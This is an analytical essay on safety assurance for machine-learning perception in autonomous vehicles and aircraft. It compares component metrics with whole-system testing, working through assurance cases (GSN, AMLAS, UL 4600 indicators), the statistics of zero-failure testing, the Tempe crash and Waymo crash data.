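The correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the driving score in Bench2Drive is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that stops halfway without harming anyone. NAVSIM's progress measure predicted this score well (0.83), but its collision measure predicted it much less well (0.45).

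SafeDrive, the planner with the best score on NAVSIM's collision measure, came only fifth of eight in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also state that their protocol for this comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it does little to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues also did not compare that measure with the number of collisions in the simulator, which would have been the more relevant test.

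Component scores predicted collisions well for detectors of varied quality in one otherwise unchanged car, and poorly where the score was an average error and the model steered the car. Nobody has yet compared enough of the best planners to know whether component scores predict how well they drive. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. It justifies using component scores to reject weak candidates early, but not accepting a vehicle because its detector scores well.

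### Working backwards from a simulated crash

Engineers could find the missing threshold in simulation by adding errors on purpose and observing when the car becomes unsafe. Singh, Hari and colleagues describe how this might work in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*. At every time step, the simulator gives the planner the true positions of all objects plus an error. The car counts as safe if it never comes within a set distance of another object. Engineers search for the boundary between sequences of errors that leave the car safe and those that don't, then use it to derive how accurately the car must detect objects at given distances ahead, behind and to the side.

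Because the method works with whole sequences, it can distinguish ten scattered misses from ten in a row, which the binomial formulas for stopped cars and taxiway signs can't. But it has to consider a huge number of sequences. Even a ten-second scenario at ten frames a second, with one pedestrian who is either detected or missed in each frame, has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

Singh and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work, such as considering only objects that might collide with the car, or using a much simpler simulator. They also suggest first finding the largest tolerable error at each time step with all other errors set to zero. This gives only an upper limit on the tolerable errors, because a car can often fail to detect a pedestrian in any single frame and still avoid a collision, but not if it fails in every frame. They report no experiments, so it is unclear whether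 the method would give usable targets.

*Zhuyi* (2022) reports that an earlier framework, Suraksha, found ten frames a second sufficient for a car with one camera in the scenarios studied. The same search could easily become infeasible for several cameras. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) feeds distorted perception to a simulated car and measures how close the car comes to other objects. It uses simplified perception and control, and reports that the size of the effects depends on the scenario tested. In the mathematical model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), accidents became visibly more likely when the probability of a perception failure rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

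The best result comes from *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), which describes a vision system that helps an aircraft detect and avoid others. The designers calculated how much each perception error would affect the whole system's risk, then trained the model to avoid the errors that mattered most. This increased safety by 37% over a baseline in their tests. The result supports the intermediate view, because information about the system improved the component. But the method assumes that perception keeps no memory of earlier images, so it doesn't suit a car that tracks objects across images.

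Even a well-derived threshold is useful only if the test data resemble the inputs the component will receive in service. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes a process for finding gaps in test data. Engineers look for a condition that the test set lacks, add examples of it, check whether the score drops, and then repeat these steps with another measure of data quality.

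Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a model that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test set and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. For a model that marks railway tracks in images, artificial fog reduced the overlap between the marked and true areas from 58% to 44%. These figures don't estimate performance in service, because Sahu and Carlan were looking for images that would make the models fail. They also took no measurements of a whole car or train. But the figures show that the same model's score can change nearly tenfold with the test set, and any prediction of system safety based on that score would change too.

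Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. Among the snowy images it let through, the miss rate was 7.9%. They don't report how many images it rejected, and a car would still need a safe way to drive past the signs in the rejected images.

### The crash in Tempe

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, cite the case as a false negative, a pedestrian the car failed to identify. They argue that recall and precision put too little emphasis on wrong predictions. (Recall does fall with every missed pedestrian, so this is an odd complaint, though it treats all misses alike.)

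The software had registered the woman, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which Volk and colleagues quote. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied. A planner has to determine whether a person's path will cross the car's, so detecting her was of little use without a stable prediction of her movement.

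Recall for this sequence could be perfect or zero, depending on what counts as a hit. It is perfect if any well-placed box around her counts, but zero if the class must also be right, because she was never classified as a pedestrian. Under either rule, recall doesn't measure how often the predicted path changed.

Volk and colleagues take the crash as a reason for metrics that measure consistency over time, but the problem would barely lower the score on their own metric. Suppose she is the only object in 50 frames, the boxes fit well, and each of the two changes in her classification counts as a tracking error. The tracking score would fall by 0.02, and the total by 0.01 if detection and tracking have equal weight. The metric's severe penalty for a likely death applies only to objects the system failed to perceive.

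PKL, by contrast, can miss classification errors. The planner that Philion and colleagues trained receives a map and the outlines of detected objects at five moments, but not the objects' classes. If the outlines were correct, changing an object's class from vehicle to bicycle would leave PKL at zero. A planner that used the class to predict movement could reveal the error, but the resulting PKL scores would apply only to cars that predict movement in the same way.

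A closed-loop test with someone crossing the road in the same way could have exposed the failure, provided someone had thought to include that scenario. Engineers who prefer component targets would need a target for the prediction as well as for the detector. It could, for example, limit how far the predicted path deviates from the real one and for how many frames in a row, much as Shahbeigi and colleagues limit a car's position error in its lane.

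## How the choice changes an assurance case

A manufacturer that has set targets for its detector still has to convince others that the car is acceptably safe. Every figure in an assurance case has to support a claim, so a manufacturer that measures components has to defend different claims from one that measures the whole car. Assurance cases are well known in the nuclear, railway and medical industries, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, although the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them in 2022.

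### One argument, written twice

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how engineers break a goal into smaller goals, and a context states the conditions under which the goal holds. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Engineers keep dividing goals until a solution supports each of the lowest ones, and they mark anything they take for granted as an assumption.

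Take the car with two sensors from the earlier calculation, which may overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. If the manufacturer measures the whole car, the argument is short:

- **Goal 1:** The car overlooks at most one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters.
- **Context:** Town streets, by day and night, at up to 50 km/h.
- **Strategy:** Argue from trials of the complete car.
- **Goal 2:** The car stays within the limit in the trials. *Solution:* the trial records.
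- **Goal 3:** The trials represent the streets and people in the context. *Solution:* a comparison with traffic surveys.

If the manufacturer measures the detector instead, the top goal and the context stay the same, but the rest grows:

- **Strategy:** Argue from separate targets for the two sensors.
- **Goal 2:** The detector misses at most 1% of encounters. *Solution:* results on labelled recordings.
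- **Goal 3:** The recordings represent the context, and their labels are correct. *Solution:* an audit of the data.
- **Goal 4:** The second sensor misses at most 2% of encounters. *Solution:* its own test results.
- **Goal 5:** Both sensors miss the same pedestrian in at most 0.1% of encounters. *Solution:* an analysis of their joint failures.
- **Goal 6:** The rest of the car responds when either sensor reports a pedestrian. *Solution:* integration tests.
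- **Goal 7:** The detector works as well on the car's own camera and computer as it did in the test. *Solution:* a repeat of the test on that hardware.

Using the component metric adds Goals 4 to 7 to the assurance case. Goal 5 is the core of the linking argument, and no score for the detector alone can support it. Trials of the complete car test these goals without anyone having to state them, but only in the situations that the trials included.

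The extra goals are easy to leave out. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose template Salay and colleagues criticised for its missing link, do provide for them. When engineers replace the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements, they must also make a "side claim" that the list is well defined, complete and valid. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own diagrams to save space, but warn that a real case has to spell them out.

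### AMLAS and the two halves of the link

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), organises assurance work into six stages, each with a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) template that engineers fill in.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which system safety requirements the component has to help fulfil, and write them as requirements on the component without naming any machine-learning metric.
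2. **Requirements.** They translate these into performance and robustness requirements on the model.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Engineers test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used.
6. **Deployment.** They install the component in the system, test it there and monitor it in service.

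The worked example in the 2025 version is the stop-sign detector that reappears in the BSI guide, with the same figures of 95% of frames within 80 metres and a mean average precision of 0.90. The performance requirement is that precision score, and the robustness requirement is that the model reach it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels allow 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements call for examples of every viable one.

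Deployment can also change the component. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely. Engineers therefore have to rerun the verification tests on that hardware, which is Goal 7 above.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes Stage 2 because a model "does not generally allow for us to measure risk or safety directly". A plain error count would treat misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph the same as misreading it as 70 mph, although the first error will annoy the driver behind and the second may kill someone.

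AMLAS belongs to the intermediate view, although it produces a safety case for a component. Its top claim is that the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment. A separate claim in stage 2 is that the model's requirements are a valid development of those allocated requirements. Hawkins and colleagues suggest supporting this claim with expert review, or with a simulation of a system whose component obeys the model's requirements. The simulation has to include signs missed in every frame as well as signs missed in scattered frames, because it tests only the errors that someone puts into it.

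An AMLAS safety case covers the link from the component down to the model. The link from the hazard down to the component rests on the assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the whole system must support this assumption. A regulator shown only the AMLAS case would have to take it on trust. Paterson and colleagues call safety assurance "a system-level issue" and want engineers to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system.

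After doctors began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A count of correct classifications would have treated this as a success, and the team had to return to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues also list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question, so AMLAS includes a place in the argument for justifying a threshold but doesn't provide the justification.

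### A target with a budget for the unexpected

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put numbers into the component's part of the argument. In their slides, *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases* (2022), the top claim about the AI is that the "data-driven component" is "sufficiently safe". Leveson would object to the wording, but underneath it the component has to meet a quantitative target, which engineers derive from the permitted failure rate of the car's whole safety function. (A second branch argues that the developers have also reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.)

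Kläs and colleagues again use a stop-sign detector as their example. It may miss a sign without flagging its output as uncertain in at most 0.2% of images, a limit they assume rather than derive. To be 99.99% confident that the detector meets this limit, they require fewer than 149 such misses in 100,000 test images of stop signs, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200. Like the earlier formulas, the calculation treats images as independent, so repeated frames of the same signs would justify less confidence.

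That is enough only if the car never leaves the conditions it was tested for. A car tested on German streets may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test representatively for everything outside the intended conditions, so Kläs and colleagues count every image from outside them as a failure:

P(failure) ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper bound on the failure rate from the test, and p_out is the share of images from outside the intended conditions. If p_out is 0.0005, p_test can be at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, which by the same method lowers the permitted number of misses to about 106. If p_out reaches 0.002, it equals the entire permitted failure rate, and even a perfect test result is not enough.

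The estimate of p_out comes from fleet data and expert judgement about where the cars go and how often signs change. Kläs and colleagues expect p_out to grow over time, so a claim about the detector that was justified at launch can become unjustified even if the detector doesn't change.

Because the target does not count misses that come with a warning, a detector that flagged every image as doubtful would meet it while being useless. The assurance case therefore needs a second claim, either that the detector gives warnings no more often than a set limit or that the car stays safe and usable when it gives one.

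### Indicators that can falsify a claim

Estimates like p_out can turn out wrong on the road. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires manufacturers to keep checking their safety cases with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) requires each indicator to have a measured metric, a threshold to compare it with, and a claim in the safety case that the comparison supports or refutes.

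How smoothly a car takes a bend is an ordinary performance indicator if no safety claim depends on it, however much it matters to passengers. A figure such as "1% false negatives on camera 1" becomes a safety performance indicator only once someone has worked out what threshold the particular vehicle needs. The definition therefore excludes a data-sheet figure on its own, but it allows indicators on components as well as on the whole car.

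For example, Goal 2 of the longer argument above claims that the detector misses at most 1% of encounters. In service nobody labels the images, so suppose the manufacturer counts a miss whenever the second sensor reports a pedestrian and the detector doesn't. During the first autumn the fleet records 10,000 encounters and 180 such misses, a rate of 1.8%, so the indicator fails and Goal 2 is false. The engineers find that most of the missed pedestrians were wearing dark coats at dusk, which the test recordings hardly included, so Goal 3 was false too.

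Goal 1 may still be true. If the two sensors' misses are independent, the car now overlooks about 0.04% of pedestrians, still below the limit of 0.1%. But the written argument no longer supports that conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues would call the fleet data a rebutting defeater for Goal 2, meaning a reason to believe the opposite, but only an undercutting defeater for Goal 1, meaning a reason to doubt it. The manufacturer could show that a looser threshold is enough or retrain the detector. Meanwhile, it could slow the cars at dusk. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists responses that range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet.

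The same indicator can also stay within its threshold while the car is unsafe. In the earlier case where the two sensors often failed together, the car overlooked three times as many pedestrians as the limit allows. The indicator counts only the detector's misses that the second sensor saw, so the detector appears better the more often both fail together. In this case the indicator would catch 70% of the misses and record about 0.7%, which is lower than if the sensors failed independently.

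Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even though its indicator holds. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by raising an alarm when an indicator on a high-level claim fails while those on the lower-level claims all hold. In the example, a run of near misses with no alert about the detector would point to Goal 5.

Indicators on the whole system are closer to the harm but slower to show that a safety claim is wrong. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. One incident in that distance doesn't refute the claim, and two are only weak evidence against it, because a fleet running exactly at the allowed rate has a 26% chance of two or more. Four or more would be hard to attribute to chance, with a probability of about 2%, but that evidence is available only after the incidents have happened. Ratiu and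 colleagues report that UL 4600 does not allow a safety case to rely only on such after-the-fact indicators.

### How much more dangerous has the system become?

A failed indicator identifies a claim that no longer holds, but not how much the risk has risen. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) try to determine that increase by linking each measurement to a risk model of the whole system.

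The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. The harm to avoid is running off the side. The risk model lists possible causes, such as markings that the camera can't see, and the barriers that could stop them from leading to this harm. One barrier switches off the network's perception when it can't be trusted, and another is emergency braking. The model uses the probability of each cause and the reliability of each barrier to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway.

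In 32 tests the switch-off barrier failed eight times, so Denney and Pai estimate its reliability at 0.75. After deployment, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. Over the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by its original standard. Adding these results to the test results lowers the reliability estimate to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.714. The estimate for obscured markings rises from 5% to 6.7%.

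With both changes, the probability of leaving the runway rises by a factor of 1.49, from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 operations. The official risk category remains "low". If the operators then relax the emergency braking too, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, and the aircraft no longer meets its approved safety target, possibly without a single accident having occurred. This is practical drift, in which people loosen one margin after another because nothing bad has happened yet.

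Denney and Pai offer the numbers only as an illustration, and the numbers are inconsistent. The update for the barrier assumes that it had to act in all ten operations, while the update for the markings assumes that they were obscured in only four. Either the barrier had to act four times and failed every time, or it had to act ten times and the markings were obscured in all ten operations. Making the counts agree would raise the factor from 1.49 to roughly 1.7 or 2.1, depending on which count is corrected.

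The indicator for the barrier allows two failures in ten operations. A barrier exactly as reliable as in the tests would fail more than twice in ten operations 47% of the time. Under the UL 4600 definition, each violation falsifies a claim, so an airport that used this threshold would repeatedly discard a true claim. A useful indicator needs to measure failures over many more operations.

The idea still holds despite these objections, and it extends the intermediate view to systems in service. Engineers measure a component, compare it with a threshold derived from a system target, and use the same model to convert a change in the component into a change in system risk. The conversion has every weakness of the model, including any assumption that the barriers fail independently.

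### When developers retrain the model

Suppose the developers retrain the car's detector, which missed people in dark coats, on more pictures taken at dusk and change nothing else in the car. The retraining would invalidate different parts of the argument in each of the two versions.

| Part of the argument | Metric on the car | Metric on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement and operational domain | Survive | Survive |
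| Test cases represent the domain | Survives, once dusk is included | Survives, once dusk is included |
| Main test results | Repeat the trials | Rerun the recordings |
| Second sensor's miss rate | No separate claim | Survives |
| Sensors rarely miss the same person | No separate claim | Check again |
| Rest of the car responds to detections | No separate claim | Survives if the output format and timing are unchanged |
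| Detector works on the car's hardware | No separate claim | Check again |

The short argument loses nearly all its evidence, because the trials used a car with a different detector. The longer argument loses less, and rerunning recordings is much cheaper than driving. This gives component metrics an advantage for anyone who updates software every few weeks.

A better score than the old model's is not enough to justify accepting a new one, because the linking argument depends on which pedestrians the detector misses as well as how many. Suppose the retrained detector misses only 0.5% of encounters, half as many as its target allows, but the second sensor also misses half of those. The car then overlooks 25 pedestrians in 10,000. The limit is ten, and the car overlooked two with the original detector, when the sensors' misses were independent. Goal 1 is now false, even though the result for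 Goal 2 has improved. Engineers can discover this without driving if the recordings contain data from both sensors and the case requires them to repeat the check on Goal 5.

After a component is retrained, developers using the scheme of Kläs and colleagues must repeat the count of misses in 100,000 images, but they can keep the estimate of p_out because it describes where the cars go. Under AMLAS, they must repeat the deployment stage for every update of the component, and the earlier stages wherever retraining has changed the data or the model.

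Reusing test data can also make it weaker evidence. If developers study the images that the old model got wrong and train the new one on them, those images are no longer a valid test of it. Even without such leakage, repeated attempts raise the chance that an unacceptable model passes. At 99.99% confidence, a model just over the limit has up to one chance in 10,000 of passing. A team that tests 100 such models, each on fresh data, has up to a 1% chance of passing at least one, and reusing the same images to guide development can raise that chance further.

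Engineers need to take the same care with records from the road. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to store indicator data with the version of the product it came from, and to consider whether a software update needs new indicators. Denney and Pai's formula would let engineers add ten operations with a new model to 32 tests of an old one, but the result would not describe either model. A manufacturer that replaces its detector every month never has more than a month of driving to support a claim about the current car, unless engineers can show that driving with earlier detectors is still valid evidence.

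## How the choice changes verification planning

The amount of driving a manufacturer needs to support a safety claim depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be. If a team attaches its metrics to the whole car, it has to plan for all of that driving and can do little of it before a complete car exists. Attaching them to components lets the team start much earlier, with much smaller tests. But the team then also has to test the argument that links the component metrics to the safety of the whole car, which removes much of this advantage.

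### Three divided by p

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, the team has to choose n so large that a system as bad as p would get through at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

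| Requirement | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| A car's detector misses at most 1% of encounters | 300 encounters |
| An aircraft's sign detector misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 signs |
| A car has at most 11 fatal crashes per billion miles | 270 million miles |
| A system fails at most once in 10⁹ hours | 3 billion hours |

The second row is Pai's limit for "No Entry" signs. An aircraft passes two of them per flight on average, so the test would take 7,500 flights. The third row is roughly the fatal accident rate for American drivers. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that rate at a little over 10 per billion miles. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a calculation of this kind in 2016.

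Those 270 million miles would only show that the car is no worse than a human driver. Showing that it meets a limit of one fatal crash per billion miles would take 3 billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would take 30 to 300 billion miles to show.

These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3/p. A system also has to be much better than its limit to be likely to pass. If its failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of passing a zero-failure test, and if its rate is a tenth of the limit, it has a 74% chance.

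### Why testing alone is not enough

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a lower figure for the same failure rate, 115,000 years, because they use a weaker standard. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. Even by this standard, 1,000 copies would have to run for more than a century.

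They also doubt that teams can meet the conditions for valid statistical testing, even for a limit as modest as one failure in 1,000. Engineers have to draw the tests at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, something has to judge correctly whether each test passed, and future operating conditions have to resemble past ones.

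Aircraft nevertheless meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because engineers know a great deal about them besides the test results. They examine the design until they are confident that it has few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n hours without failure are likely. This lets them proceed in stages. If the first small fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and that year's experience supports the claim for the next.

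Most of this confidence comes from examining the design. If engineers are justifiably 95% sure that a system has no faults, then even before any testing it has at least a 95% chance of never failing because of one. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to extending claims in stages when the claims rest only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method when there is justified confidence beforehand. He also points out that the earliest users bear the most risk.

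A pedestrian detector can't benefit from this argument in the same way, because it is known to miss some pedestrians and so nobody is 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers arrive at a trained model by experiment and can't explain how it works well enough to predict where it will fail. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they therefore want engineers to treat trained components as untrusted and to check or guard them while they run.

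A team can examine the design of a conventional guard, or of the code that counts six detections out of 12, and gain enough confidence for short tests to suffice. It can only measure how often the trained part fails, which is practical for limits of about one failure in 1,000 or 10,000. The architecture has to provide the rest of the required safety. As with Winther and Fredriksen's monitor, this is harder to arrange in a car than in a chemical plant.

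### Cheap images and expensive encounters

Component tests can be far smaller. Pai's target for the model is a recall of 0.9 per image, and a test on 200 independent images with no more than 12 misses would show with 95% confidence that a model meets it. This doesn't establish the limit on missed signs, because misses in successive images of a sign are correlated. Testing that limit still takes 15,000 signs.

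Images also mislead people who count them as trials. A camera that takes 12 images of every sign produces 15,000 images from only 1,250 signs. For a claim about missed signs, those are 1,250 trials, and they support a limit 12 times weaker than 15,000 signs would. Even for a claim about recall per image, they are worth fewer than 15,000 independent images. A standard formula in survey statistics gives the effective number:

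effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of images per sign, and ρ is the correlation between the model's misses on the same sign. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the 15,000 images provide about as much information as 2,300 independent images. Collecting images of more signs is therefore better than collecting more images of each sign.

The test data must also match the operational domain. If one sign in 20 appears in fog, a random sample of 15,000 signs contains about 750 in fog. If the component detects all 750, the team has shown only that the component misses fewer than 0.4% of signs in fog, which is 20 times the overall limit. A team that tests by flying has to wait for fog, while a team that tests components can collect extra foggy images. The team testing components must then weight the results by how often fog really occurs, or the overall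 miss rate will be wrong.

### A misclassification rate weighted by expected use

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines this weighting with a target derived from the system. Its main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. Engineers examine each data item passed between the vehicle's components and ask what would happen if it arrived too late, had the wrong value or did not arrive. For instance, if the classifier misidentifies a pipe, the path planner may steer the vehicle too close to it.

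They arrange such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to a hazard. They start with a tolerable probability for the hazard at the top and divide it among the failures at the bottom, trying different divisions until they find one the components can achieve. One of these failures is a misclassification, so the classifier gets its own limit.

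Dong and colleagues suggest basing the probability at the top of the tree on the record of human divers or people who operate such vehicles remotely. They warn that these data may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. Their example therefore shows how a limit at the top would determine the limits further down the tree, but doesn't give a value for it.

They then estimate how often the classifier will be wrong in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate λᵢ in each cell and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls into that cell:

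λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

This is Pai's sum over all possible inputs, with similar inputs grouped together. A team that cares only about dangerous errors can count just those, such as red traffic lights that the model classifies as green, and leave out green lights it classifies as red.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square, in which a model must assign each point to one of two classes. The first set comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge that resembles Braband and Schäbe's puzzle of points in a plane.

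| Dataset | Error rate on test points | Average error rate over all cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The last two columns show why weighting matters. In the Siemens data, the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points also lie, so weighting by use raises the estimate by nearly two thirds.

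The gap between the first column and the last is more troubling. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If the test points also represent real use, the error rate on them is already an estimate of λ, but for the sparse data it is almost ten times the weighted figure. A likely reason is that in cells with no data, they treat the model's most frequent label as correct, so a cell that the model consistently gets wrong counts as right. This would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells should be empty.

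The confidence bounds also need checking. For the Siemens data, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.4891% and an upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate, which gives the reported bound only if the column they label as variance actually contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound is about 0.88%.

The set of possible images is too large to divide into cells and examine one by one. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle), use those numbers to estimate the expected use, and test a random sample of small regions around real images. In the underwater study, which used six kinds of object in a simulated tank, training the model on deliberately altered images made it more reliable. On a real ground robot that reads traffic signs, the same training cut the model's mean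 average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the assessment indicated that the training might make the robot's classifier less reliable.

The method depends on seven stated assumptions, including that inputs are evenly distributed within each cell and that the errors in the various estimates are independent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the data are representative may fail in practice, because developers usually balance training data across classes. They also treat successive inputs as independent. Their λ is a rate for single images, so engineers need a linking expression to estimate collisions from it.

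### Evidence from one driverless fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now driven far enough to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes.

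These figures imply about 1,020 expected injury crashes and 180 actual ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also imply about three serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine serious crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

The fleet has now driven about the 270 million miles that the earlier table gives for deaths, but the zero-failure rule requires a record with no fatal crashes. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal reports include a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so this one counts, and one fatal crash raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles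 between April and June 2026. At that pace, testing a limit of one fatal crash per billion miles would take 15 years.

Results for smaller subsets of the data are also uncertain. In its figures through March 2026, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and would have none 29% of the time. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected (13, compared with 340), but the difference for head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated (eight, compared with 11) was not statistically significant.

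Waymo compiled these figures itself from crash reports it must submit to the federal government. It builds the human benchmark from police records for the areas where it operates. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes, for unreported crashes, but it can't adjust for time of day.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. IIHS sorted the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 itself and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where there were few data, their crash rate was 4% higher. The study supports Waymo's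 results but covers less than a fifth of the latest mileage. IIHS also found that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old vehicles. They think the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. That would matter to a city choosing between robotaxis and newer ordinary cars, but a claim about the whole system does not depend on whether the braking or the driving software prevents the crashes.

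Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, which is a more serious limitation for verification. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless service on freeways in November 2026 after its cars drove into restricted areas. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a recall notice listed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes since the start of October, none of which caused a collision. Waymo's comparison would not have included these incidents, because it counts only crashes and excludes freeways. A safety performance indicator for entering closed lanes could have detected them.

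### Tests at both levels

A sensible plan uses each kind of test for the claim it can support. The car with two sensors, which may overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, shows how much testing this takes.

| Stage | Claim | Minimum test without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Component gate | The detector misses at most 1% of encounters | 300 recorded encounters |
| Component gate | The second sensor misses at most 2% | 150 recorded encounters |
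| Integration | Both miss the same pedestrian in at most 0.1% | 3,000 encounters recorded with both sensors |
| Integration | The car responds when either sensor reports a pedestrian | Every hazardous scenario, in simulation and on a track |
| Operation | The car overlooks at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters on the road |

The component gates come first because they take little effort to run. A detector that fails them can't go into the car, and the closed-loop studies suggest that component scores are good enough to reject weak candidates. The team should report results separately for darkness, rain and partly hidden pedestrians, and collect more recordings of any condition with few examples.

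The test of joint misses needs as many encounters as the test of the whole car, because both have the same limit. Attaching the metrics to components doesn't reduce the number of encounters the team needs for the system claim. But it lets the team record the encounters once, before the braking and steering are finished, and replay them for every new version of the detector.

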